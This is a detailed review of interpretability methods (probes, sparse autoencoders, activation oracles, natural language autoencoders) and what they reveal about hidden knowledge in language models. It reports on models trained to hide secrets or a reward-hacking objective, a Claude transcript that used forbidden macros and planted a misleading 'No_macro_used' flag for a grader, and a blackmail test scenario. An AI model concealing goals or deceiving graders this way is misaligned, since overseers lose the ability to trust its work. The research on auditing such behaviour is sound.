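A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not require a question. Researchers train it to rebuild activations from a learned dictionary of directions, using only a few entries at a time. An encoder turns the activation x into a code z, which has one number for each entry, and a decoder adds up the entries in those proportions to produce the reconstruction x̂. Peng and colleagues give one common form of the loss as

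‖x̂ − x‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared distance between the reconstruction and the original. In the second, ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in the code, and λ sets how heavily the loss penalises that sum. For example, if the dictionary entries are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), the codes (2, 0, 0) and (3, 1, 1) both reconstruct the activation (2, 0) exactly. But ‖z‖₁ is 2 for the first and 5 for the second, so the penalty favours the first, which has only one active entry. Some SAEs instead keep the K largest numbers in the code and set the rest to zero.

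The loss does not refer to meaning, so the entries need to be labelled afterwards. Usually a language model compares texts on which an entry is strongly active with texts on which it is not, and describes the difference. To test the description, a language model marks which other texts contain the described concept, and researchers compare these marks with the entry's values on those texts. Entries labelled this way include "Protests or actions of dissent" in news headlines and "A person named Katie or Kathryn" in congressional speeches.

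*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) explains that this test cannot distinguish a description of what an entry represents from a description of something that merely accompanies it. A label that passes the test may therefore fail when the data change, like a probe that relies on a spurious correlate.

A dictionary can also lack a feature for the property under investigation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in a reward model, a model that scores answers during training. An SAE trained on generic text gave an automated investigator features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but no feature for reward-model bias, which explained all of these habits. In earlier work on the same kind of model, investigators with an SAE succeeded when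 the SAE's training data included the documents that had taught the model about these biases, but failed when it did not. An SAE's gaps can therefore depend on its training data, and investigators may not know where they are.

### SAE features against ordinary probes

Two large tests in 2025 compared SAEs with simpler methods on concepts that researchers had specified in advance. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) assembled the 113 yes-or-no tasks mentioned earlier and trained ordinary probes on the activations of the last token and other probes on SAE codes. For each SAE probe, they fitted a linear probe to only the entries, usually 16 or 128, whose average values differed most between positive and negative examples.

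The experiment tested whether an SAE's dictionary is a better starting point for a probe than the raw activation. Both kinds of probe used the same labels, so it did not compare labelled methods with unlabelled ones.

Kantamneni and colleagues simulated how a practitioner would choose a probe. For each task, they picked whichever of five ordinary probing methods had the best validation score and recorded its test score. They then repeated the process with SAE probes added to the options. With up to 1,024 training examples, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, but including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score.

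The researchers had expected SAE features to help most when training data were poor, because a few readable features might be easier to learn from than thousands of raw activations. They reduced the training set to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, and flipped up to half of the labels. SAE probes had no meaningful advantage on average under any of these conditions. On eight tasks where the test texts differed from the training texts, for example by being in another language, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression on the raw activations.

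Readable entries helped the researchers diagnose some failures. In a task to detect the phrase "living room", one of the eight selected entries was described as "objects and materials related to scientific experiments". Keeping only the most relevant entry raised AUROC on the shifted data by 0.024. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could also identify spurious correlations and poor data.

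The other test, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), used 500 concepts at each of four places in two Gemma 2 models. The training set for each concept had 144 texts. GPT-4o mini wrote the half that expressed the concept, and the Gemma model under study wrote the other half without instructions to include it. Wu and colleagues estimated that each text cost under $0.00006 to generate, which is less than a cent for one concept's training set. The test set also contained harder negatives, such as texts that used a related word in a different sense. Difference of means was among the best methods for detecting concepts, and SAEs were "not competitive". According to Peng and colleagues, four baselines beat the SAE, including logistic regression and asking a language model whether the concept was present.

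The 500 concepts came from the automatic labels of SAE entries, and if a label is wrong, an SAE can do badly even though the entry tracks something real. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, found some support for this explanation on the benchmark's other task, steering a model into expressing a concept. When they selected and labelled the entries with a supervised procedure, SAEs performed almost as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains relatively few parameters. But the improvement required supervision, and it does not show that SAEs would also catch up on detection.

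Peng and colleagues accept the negative results and argue that they are unsurprising, because an SAE's reconstruction gives a probe less information than the original activation does. This explanation is incomplete, because a probe with few training examples might still benefit if the remaining information is better organised. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this and found no benefit.

Peng and colleagues also argue, more persuasively, that both tests supply the concept in advance and so give no evidence that probes would be better than SAEs at discovery. The tests give no evidence that SAEs would be better either, so the case for SAEs has to rest on other results, such as their use in generating hypotheses about headlines. Google DeepMind's interpretability team lowered the priority of SAE research in response to the negative evidence.

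### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions in plain language about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained oracles for four models, each starting from a copy of the model whose activations it would read. A prompt to an oracle contains placeholder tokens followed by a question, such as whether the text is positive in sentiment. After an early layer of the oracle, the researchers add the activation v that they want to read to the placeholder's own activation h:

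h′ = h + ‖h‖ v / ‖v‖

This keeps the direction of v but gives it the same length as h. For example, if h has length 5 and v has length 20, the formula shrinks v to a quarter of its length before adding it. The oracle then processes the rest of the prompt as usual.

Each open-model oracle was trained on about a million examples to interpret these inputs. Some were questions about the assistant's behaviour in conversations where it had received an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate. Others were yes-or-no questions made from seven labelled datasets. In a third group, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations. These examples needed no labels because the answers were already in the text.

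Training an oracle therefore still requires questions with known answers, but they don't have to be about the property an investigator will later ask about. The investigator relies on the oracle to generalise to that property. Karvonen and colleagues found some evidence that it can. They tested an oracle on models trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it, and it named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals.

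The researchers also taught models facts about 100 fictional people, such as each person's favourite food. The oracle had to answer questions about these facts using only the activations from a sentence giving the person's name. Its accuracy was about 14% for the open models, compared with about 5% without oracle training. For Claude Haiku 3.5, it was 35%. The researchers could not train linear probes on this dataset because often only three to five people shared an attribute, but probes reached 25% on a related dataset with more examples. An oracle can therefore be used when labels are too scarce to train a probe, although its answers in this test were usually wrong.

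Oracles also tend to give an answer even when they have little basis for one. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own, rewording a question changed the scores by up to 10% in either direction. In one case, the oracle was asked why a model had given a particular answer about bypassing electronic locks, and it invented an explanation about memorable brand names. The question can also suggest a plausible answer, so if an investigator asks whether a model suspects it is being tested, a "yes" is weaker evidence than a description that mentions testing unprompted.

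An oracle's failure to report something can also mislead. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained copies of Qwen3-8B to hint at one of five secret words, then trained an oracle on each copy's activations. They expected that an oracle might read a model better after training on that model. Instead, it often became worse at naming that model's secret word. The results for models trained only on the hinting task were:

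| Activations used to train the oracle | Exact word named | Word or a close associate named |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 94% | 99% |
| Model with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| Model with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

A linear probe could still decode the word from the oracle's own activations, so the information had not disappeared. Further tests traced the failure to changes that training had made in the oracle's middle and later layers. The oracle may learn to ignore a word that is present in every training activation, because such a word never helps to distinguish one correct answer from another. The differences were smaller for models trained to refuse requests for the word, and these models were harder for all the oracles to read.

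The probes in this study also identified the secret word from the hinting models' activations with near-perfect accuracy. However, examples from the same fine-tuned models appeared in both the training and test data, so the probes may have identified the individual model rather than the word.

### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without a question from the investigator. Like an SAE, it converts the activation into a code and then rebuilds it, but the code is ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make one from two copies of the model they want to study. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a token and writes a description. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces an activation. Training minimises the average of

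‖h − AR(z)‖²

where h is the original activation, z is the description, and AR(z) is the reconstruction. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus this error divided by the error from always guessing the average activation. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the fraction is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

The reconstructor learns by regression, which makes small changes to its weights to reduce the error. The verbaliser affects the error only through the words it chooses, so it cannot be trained this way, and the researchers use reinforcement learning instead. For the open models, for example, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely.

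Training was unstable when the verbaliser and reconstructor both started as plain copies of the model, so the researchers added an initial supervised stage. It used summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of the text leading up to each activation. The verbaliser learned to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. The fraction of variance explained was typically about 0.3 to 0.4 after this stage, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

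The summaries also made the descriptions readable. In early experiments without the supervised stage, some runs ended in garbled text even though reconstruction kept improving. A penalty during reinforcement learning also keeps the verbaliser close to its initial writing style. To test whether the descriptions contained a hidden code, the researchers paraphrased them, shuffled their points or translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so it depended mostly on the ordinary meaning of the text.

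Human judgement enters an NLA through the supervised stage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prompted Claude to identify the features a language model would use to predict the next words, so the first descriptions reflected Claude's idea of what such a model represents. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. People also choose which layer to examine, and either people or another language model must interpret the descriptions.

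An NLA can mention a property that nobody thought to ask about, as one did when its descriptions suggested that Claude suspected it was being tested. It may also detect information that the activations encode nonlinearly, which a linear probe would miss. However, it may be unable to put some information into words. For example, a model with a hidden trigger may be unable to describe that trigger even if other methods can detect it.

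NLAs also take far more computation than probes. Reinforcement learning for the Gemma-3-27B NLA took 1.5 days on 16 processors. A trained NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would require generating about 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider longer transcripts impractical to cover in full.

### Explanations that identify without describing

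NLA descriptions contain many false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description included the false statement that the text referred to a source called *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. Statements were more reliable when they concerned a text's general theme rather than specific details, and when they recurred at several nearby tokens rather than appearing once. Reconstruction improved during training, but the rate of false statements stayed roughly constant.

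The researchers could check these statements against the text, but the patterns they found may not hold for statements about what the model plans or believes.

Šekrst and Geld argue that the problem lies in the test that NLAs have to pass. A successful reconstruction shows that the description contains enough information to identify the activation, but a description can identify something and still be wrong about it. If someone at a party describes a guest as "the woman drinking wine", the listener can find her even if her glass contains grape juice. Similarly, a reconstructor can use a false statement about a Korean historical source as a clue that the activation concerns Korean history.

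*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested whether descriptions from one released NLA only identify an activation or also describe it accurately. The test used the reconstructor to measure how well different descriptions matched an activation. The NLA's own description matched the activation better than descriptions of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It matched better than versions of itself with one claim made false only 60.2% of the time, where chance is 50%. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, the 95% interval is about 47% to 73%, so the result is compatible with guessing.

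This experiment treated the NLA's original description as true, although such descriptions often contain errors. Some comparisons may therefore have been between two false claims, which would push the result towards chance. In the same kind of test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that removing true statements from descriptions harmed reconstruction more on average than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to judge individual statements reliably.

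Another way to test a description is to edit it and see whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyming couplet, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed this to a mouse, computed how the reconstructed activation changed, and added the difference to Claude's activation. Claude then changed its rhyme as intended about half the time. This is better evidence than reconstruction alone, because it connects the description to the model's output. But Šekrst and Geld point out that adding this difference may introduce the content of the edit, much as an instruction in the prompt would. The model might then write about a mouse even if the original description had misrepresented the activation.

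Probes also make mistakes, but an investigator with labelled test examples can estimate how often. An NLA description makes many different claims, so an overall reconstruction score doesn't give the error rate for claims about the property being studied. To estimate that rate, the investigator would have to label examples for that property.

### From a proposed property to a probe

Investigators can combine these methods with probes, using an NLA or SAE to suggest a property and a probe to measure it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using NLAs to generate hypotheses and then testing them by other means. An investigator could run an NLA on transcripts of puzzling behaviour, look for recurring themes, turn one theme into a definition, label examples and train a probe. The results of Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that, once the property has been named, an ordinary probe is usually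 at least as good as one based on SAE features. An ordinary probe also takes little enough compute to run on every message.

The labelled negatives should include cases that fit a rival explanation. For example, if NLA descriptions suggest that a model represents a user as a doctor, the negatives should include medical conversations with people who are not doctors. Otherwise, the probe may learn to detect medical vocabulary. These negatives let the investigator make a close comparison that NLA training does not require.

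The investigator also needs new examples for the final test. Suppose someone searches 16,000 SAE features for the one that best separates 20 positive texts from 20 negative ones. Even if the features were independent random scores, the best would probably have an AUROC of about 0.85 on those 40 texts, but its expected AUROC on new texts would be 0.5.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that future researchers could train a reconstructor to turn written descriptions directly into probes, which might remove the need for a labelled training set. Researchers would still need labelled examples to test how well each probe worked.

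None of these steps shows whether the model uses the property. Showing this requires a separate intervention. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) combines feature extraction with such a test in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 124 million weights. The model had to supply the recipient's name at the end of sentences in which two people go somewhere and one gives something to the other. An SAE produced features that were much more active for particular names. Removing one of these features reduced the model's preference for the matching name by 0.7 units, compared with an average lead of 3.73 for the correct name. But removing fifteen such features at once still left the model correct on 98% of the sentences.

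The features that responded most exclusively to one name tended to have less effect when removed, with a correlation of −0.56. This result comes from one small model and one artificial task, so it may not hold elsewhere, but it shows that an investigator can't assume the most selective feature has the largest effect on the model's answers. Munigety also tested the features on new names, new content words and reworded sentences. Their effect on the answers weakened substantially, even where they still responded to the right names. An investigator who applies a detector to a new kind of text may therefore need to repeat the intervention, even if the detector's accuracy has not changed.

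## Evidence of hidden knowledge and whether probes missed it

Reports that a network knows more than it says describe three different situations, and only one of them is a failure of probing:

- Concealed knowledge is information that the output doesn't state but a probe finds.
- Missed knowledge is information that the activations hold but that a probe trained to find it fails to detect.
- Unasked knowledge is information that nobody trained a probe to find.

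Many of the most striking recent discoveries are of knowledge that no one had trained a probe to detect. They show that researchers can miss what a network knows because they have to choose a property before training a probe, but they don't show that a probe would have failed. It is harder to establish that a trained probe missed something, because it can score equally badly whether it failed to detect the information or the information wasn't there.

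### Facts that a model ranks correctly but does not state

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measures knowledge in a way that works for both a model's output and its activations. For each question, it scores a set of right and wrong answers and calculates K, the share of right-wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher, much like an AUROC.

They define a model as having hidden knowledge if a score based on its activations gives a clearly higher average K than any score based on its output probabilities.

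They tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion weights on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. Each model generated 1,000 answers per question, and the researchers added the correct answer if it was missing. The activation-based score came from a linear probe trained on other questions. The output-based scores were the model's probability of generating the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and its probability of replying "True" when asked whether the answer was correct.

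One question is which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus, and B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The candidate answers for Gemma-2-9B included two right ones ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The probability of generating an answer ranks the right one higher in three pairs, the probability of "True" does so in five, and the probe does so in all eight.

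The probe had the highest average K for every model and every kind of question. On average, its K was 40% higher than that of the best output-based score (as 0.70 is to 0.50), but the difference ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. Some of these cases may be luck. A random score would rank one right answer above four wrong ones 20% of the time, but above 50 wrong ones only 2% of the time, so luck is a less likely explanation when the model produced many different wrong answers.

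The probe also often failed to rank a right answer first when the model had produced one. At least one of the model's own answers was right for 44.3% of the questions, but the answer the probe ranked highest was right for only 23.7%, compared with 21.2% for the model's usual answer.

Hadas Orgad and colleagues reported a similar gap in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024). They probed activations at the tokens that state the answer and found that models sometimes encode the correct answer while generating a wrong one. They also used a probe to choose among 30 generated answers.

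Both studies describe hidden knowledge, but the comparison in *Inside-Out* is incomplete. Its definition of hidden knowledge refers to any score based on output probabilities, and Gekhman and colleagues tried only three. They also trained the probe on labelled answers, while they used the output probabilities without any such training. A classifier trained on those probabilities might have narrowed the gap between the probe and the output-based scores.

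### How much the output already reveals

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) argue that researchers have often credited probes with finding information that was visible in the output. They had models write the conclusions of logical arguments, then trained probes to predict whether each conclusion was correct. For comparison, they trained a classifier on ten simple features of the written answer, such as its length and completeness.

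When a keyword rule supplied the labels, the text classifier had an AUROC of 0.870 on new kinds of argument, and the probe had 0.856. The text classifier's lead grew when language-model judges supplied stricter labels. For a model with 4 billion weights, the text classifier then had 0.947 and the probe had 0.818. The models usually failed by writing fragments, so a reader could see that the answer was wrong.

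This removes the evidence for hidden knowledge in that experiment, but, as Villuri and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that the activations held none. The problem is also less serious for *Inside-Out*, where the candidate answers are short names. Length and completeness would not explain why a probe scores "Volvo Buses" above "BMW Group".

Villuri and colleagues next asked models to judge conclusions with a single word, YES or NO, so that the wording could not give the answer away. Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 600 million weights, answered YES to all 1,200 questions, although half of the conclusions did not follow. A linear probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96 on argument structures not in its training data.

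Most of this information was also in the model's output scores, though not in the word it produced. Before choosing a token, a language model gives every possible token a score called a logit. The answer margin is the logit for YES minus the logit for NO, and the model answers YES when the margin is above zero. Suppose two valid conclusions have margins of 5 and 4, and two invalid ones have margins of 3 and 2. The model answers YES to all four, but the margin ranks both valid conclusions above both invalid ones, so raising the threshold from 0 to 3.5 would make every answer correct. For Qwen3-0.6B, the actual margins had an AUROC of 0.89, and fitting a new threshold raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%.

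| Task | Model | AUROC of answer margin | AUROC of probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical conclusions | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Logical conclusions | Qwen3-4B | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Logical conclusions | Qwen3-8B | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Grid, two or three moves | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grid, four to six moves | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.54 | 0.58 |

Much of the probe's success in the logic task came from how plausible a conclusion sounded by itself, rather than whether it followed from the premises. When the researchers removed the premises from the prompt, a probe still reached 0.82.

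The grid task rules this out. An ant starts at the origin and follows instructions such as moving three units left and two up, and the model judges a statement about where the ant ends up. The wrong statements give the true endpoints of other paths, so the statement alone doesn't show whether it is true. On short paths, the probe detected noticeably more knowledge than the answer margin did, a modest case of hidden knowledge. On long paths, neither detected much.

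Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work called hidden knowledge is already in the logits. Their evidence is convincing for yes-or-no judgements by small models. But a misplaced threshold cannot explain the result on factual questions, because K compares answers to the same question, and adding a constant to all their scores would not change the ranking. The probe in *Inside-Out* also beat the probability of "True", which is similar to an answer margin.

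Whether information counts as hidden also depends on how much of the output an observer can see. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed images to models that process both pictures and text and asked whether a certain object, such as a blue sphere, was present. The logits for "Yes" and "No" mainly carried information that affects the answer, such as how much noise the researchers had added to the image. Classifiers trained on more of the highest logits could also predict the object's size and material, which the question had not mentioned, and to some degree the properties of other objects. Many companies let users see the top 20 logits. A user who has those numbers learns far more than one who reads only the word "Yes", even without access to the activations.

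### Secrets that researchers planted

Researchers can judge these methods more easily when they have trained a model to hide something, because they know what it is hiding. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, created three kinds of model that use a secret while denying that they have it. One gives hints about a word without saying it. Another gives advice suited to a man or to a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. The third follows instructions encoded in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, without revealing them. A smaller language model, the auditor, then tries to identify the secret using various methods.

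The most successful methods were writing the start of a confession for the model to continue and having the model write the user's next message instead of its own. With these methods, which did not use activations, the auditor identified the user's gender and the encoded instructions more than 90% of the time. Methods based on activations, such as SAEs and the logit lens, generally helped too, but less. The logit lens converts an activation from a middle layer directly into predicted tokens. When the prompts asked for the secret word directly, almost no method worked.

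Activation oracles did somewhat better than these earlier internal methods. On the encoded instructions, the oracle that Karvonen and colleagues trained was right 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method based on activations. Its lead was larger on the secret word described earlier, but it still usually failed there.

Cywiński and colleagues give a reason for the weak results that would also apply to probes. A model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so the secret may be absent from the activations during a refusal, in which case even a perfect probe would not find it.

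The researchers did not test a trained probe, so all three secrets are unasked knowledge. A probe could probably have found some of them. To find the user's gender, an investigator could label conversations in which users mention their gender, train a probe on the original model and apply it to the secretive one. The auditor already knew that the secret was the user's gender, so would have known what to label. The researchers chose the encoded instructions, so labels for them are plentiful, but a probe could identify an instruction to reply in Polish only if Polish was among its labels. For secret words, Bersia and Gaintseva's probes told five words apart almost perfectly, though they may have recognised the individual models. An auditor who had to consider every word in the dictionary would have a much harder task.

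Comparing a model with its original version makes the secret word easier to find. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activation from the secretive model's for the same prompt, then used an NLA to describe the difference. They recovered the word from most of the models using prompts that did not mention the secret. The most informative tokens came before the user's message, so the model did not have to answer a question.

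Some of these successes are weak evidence. The NLA's descriptions included "book" for nearly every model, including those with a different secret, so its appearance for the model whose secret was "book" proves little. For most words, though, the secret appeared much more often in descriptions of the right model than in descriptions of the others. Training the NLA further on six of the secrets improved its results on new ones. On seven held-out Qwen2.5-7B models, the share of descriptions that included the secret word rose from 9.2% to 35.8%. The gain for Gemma-3-12B was smaller, from 5.9% to 10.0%.

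The advantage was also smaller for broader secrets. Blasi Núñez and colleagues examined three models that other researchers had trained to give harmful advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. An automated grader scored each method's account of the training from 1 to 5. NLAs averaged 2.67, activation oracles 3.18, and a method that combines several simpler ways of reading activation differences averaged 3.55. An investigator who could only question the models scored 1.80. Here too, someone who suspected that a model gave harmful medical advice could easily train a probe for it.

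### A hidden objective

The version of Claude Haiku 3.5 mentioned earlier, which exploits supposed reward-model biases, was trained to hide something more elaborate. Samuel Marks and colleagues introduced this kind of model in 2025. They first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 of these biases, including a preference for chocolate in recipes and an aversion to recommending doctors. They then trained it to exploit 47 of them and conceal that it was doing so.

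Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an automated auditor, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, investigate such a model. The auditor could question the model and use a varying set of tools. To win, it had to establish that the model knew about these biases as a documented phenomenon, not just list odd habits. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Auditors without an NLA won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

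The improvement is large in relative terms, but auditors with an NLA still failed in at least 85% of attempts. The grading may also have slightly favoured them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the earlier rubric undervalued evidence from the model's internals, which an NLA is good at providing, so they added a rule that gave credit for it. NLAs also gave no benefit when auditors could search only the documents from the model's pretraining. In that setting, a search for "reward model" often turned up the invented study almost immediately.

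The NLA may have gotten some of its information about reward-model bias from its own weights rather than from the activations. The part that writes the descriptions started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already contained information about the invented study. However, an NLA trained at a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models, and earlier researchers had also failed to find features for reward-model bias in later layers. If the descriptions had come from the weights alone, the choice of layer should have mattered less.

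This objective was unasked knowledge, and a probe could plausibly have detected it. Earlier researchers had found an SAE feature for reward-model bias just before the middle of the network. Much like a linear probe, an SAE detects a feature by comparing a weighted sum of the activation with a threshold, so a probe with suitable weights should be able to detect the bias too. The hard part was thinking to look for the bias. An auditor who noticed the chocolate could have trained an excellent probe for chocolate in recipes and still not learned what the habits had in common.

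### Behaviour that nobody planted

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used NLAs to investigate unexplained behaviour in Claude models before their release. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English prompts in another language. The researchers ran an NLA on five such conversations, with replies in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. The NLA's descriptions mentioned the language of the reply well before the reply began, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages.

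In the Russian example, the NLA's descriptions began to mention Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The descriptions suggested that the model was trying to infer the user's "real" native language from faint cues. The researchers guessed that it had learned to do this from faulty training data, and they later found examples in which foreign prompts had been translated into English but the replies had not. These examples are strong independent evidence for the NLA's account.

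Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find it hard to imagine what question would have led a supervised method to the same observation. That seems too pessimistic, because a reply in Russian is a reason to ask whether the model represented the user as a Russian speaker. An investigator could have trained a probe to detect a writer's native language, using English texts by people whose first language is known. The signal persisted over long stretches of the conversation, so the probe would have had a good chance of finding it. The NLA's advantage was that it revealed the pattern without requiring a hypothesis or labels.

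In another test, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 to do a calculation with a tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool and had relied on that result. A separate analysis of how SAE features influenced the output supported this explanation. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active before the tool ran, so a probe for the answer's last two digits might also have revealed the early calculation.

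In a more worrying case, from the training of Claude Mythos Preview, the model used a macro (a stored sequence of commands) even though its instructions forbade them. It also added a variable called "No_macro_used" with the value "True". The model wrote nothing about a grader, but the NLA's descriptions mentioned one and presented the variable as a way to mislead the grader. This is only one transcript, and the false variable is suspicious enough that a careful reader might have guessed its purpose without an NLA.

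In a simpler experiment on a similar situation, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while a formula in its instructions rewarded even numbers. Without the formula, the model always gave an odd number. With it, the model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the NLA's descriptions did. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in those descriptions, converted the change into a steering direction and applied it to the model. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after steering in a random direction.

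This intervention supports the description because it changed only what the formula rewarded, not which kind of number the model should give. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers apparently could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. A probe would have exact labels here, since the investigator decides which numbers the formula rewards. That probe might not work on a task like the one with the macro, where no one states how the grader will score the answer.

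### Unstated suspicion of being tested

The researchers tested the evidence for unstated evaluation awareness more systematically. In one safety test, Claude learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 decided against blackmail without mentioning a test, but an NLA description called the situation "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

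To measure how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each transcript's responses. An automated grader judged whether the NLA's description of each token's activation showed awareness of a test, and one such description was enough to flag the transcript. Under this rule, small error rates add up. If each description had a 1% chance of a false alarm, and the errors were independent, the chance of flagging an innocent transcript would be

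1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

The researchers therefore needed to know how often the method flagged conversations that were not tests. Anthropic reports that it flagged less than 1% of conversations from ordinary use of its chatbot, compared with 16% in a test of destructive actions during coding and 26% in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. The method also flagged two of 50 real transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and both were about designing evaluations.

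Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treated those two cases, or 4%, as an approximate noise level. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on seven of those Claude never stated a suspicion. However, two cases out of 50 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 14%, so rates only slightly above 5% are weak evidence. The 26% on SWE-bench Verified is harder to explain as noise.

Comparing tests with real use was one of three manipulations that should change how strongly the model suspects it is being tested. In another, the researchers had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. The rate of flagged transcripts fell or stayed the same for all eleven, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise. A method that only detected artificial-looking text could produce both this result and the one from comparing tests with real use.

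The third manipulation left the prompts unchanged. The researchers steered the model along the difference between its activations for a prompt saying it was being tested and for a matched control prompt. On all six evaluations, steering towards this direction raised the rate of flagged transcripts and steering away lowered it. The decrease is more informative than the increase, because adding a representation of testing to an activation should make an accurate NLA mention testing. In a separate set of nine evaluations, Claude showed enough awareness for steering to reduce in three, and steering away lowered both the signs of awareness that Claude stated and those that only the NLA found.

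That result also suggests that a probe would have worked to some extent. The steering vector is a single direction in the activations, and part of the model's natural awareness seems to lie along it, so a linear probe could measure that part. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that linear probes may detect unstated awareness. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* had already described probes for this property in 2025, so the idea of looking for it did not depend on an NLA. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses linear probes on six open models with 7 to 49 billion weights, and separately has a language model judge how far the models put their awareness into words.

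Evaluation awareness in Claude is therefore unasked knowledge only in that this study did not train a probe for it. A probe would have problems too, since Noël found that its direction can depend heavily on the wording of the prompts used to build it. Testing the NLA and a probe on the same transcripts, with the same three manipulations, would show whether the NLA finds cases the probe misses.

A probe might do better in some tests because it takes little enough compute to run on every token. In the blackmail test, the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than the number in which Claude openly said it suspected a test. The statement took up a small part of a response several thousand tokens long, so a sample of 50 tokens could easily miss it. But sampling was not the only problem, because the NLA's descriptions of tokens right next to the statement did not mention testing either.

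### Knowledge that a probe sought and missed

None of these findings about secretive models or Claude is a direct case of a probe missing knowledge. Cywiński and colleagues did not test a trained probe, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not compare their NLAs with one. To show that a probe missed something, a researcher needs a failed probe and separate evidence that the information was in the activations the probe read. Othello-GPT meets both conditions, since linear probes largely failed to identify the colours of the discs although the network tracked the board. But a linear probe succeeded after researchers changed the labels.

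The probe may have missed knowledge about the long paths in the grid task, where its AUROC was only 0.58. Villuri and colleagues interpret this score as a lack of knowledge, which is plausible for such a small model. But they trained the probe to predict whether the stated position was correct. To judge that, a model has to work out where the ant is and then compare that position with the stated one, and it might do only the first step. A linear probe could then fail even if the activations held both positions, because a weighted sum generally cannot show whether two numbers match. Training a probe to predict the ant's coordinates would test this possibility.

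Models trained to keep a secret would allow a clearer test. An investigator could train a gender probe on the original model, confirm that it works on ordinary conversations, and then apply it to the model that hides the user's gender. The best time to apply it would be while the model is writing advice suited to that gender. If the probe failed then, it would have missed information the model was using. A failure while the model was refusing to reveal the gender would be much weaker evidence, because the model might not be using the information at that point.
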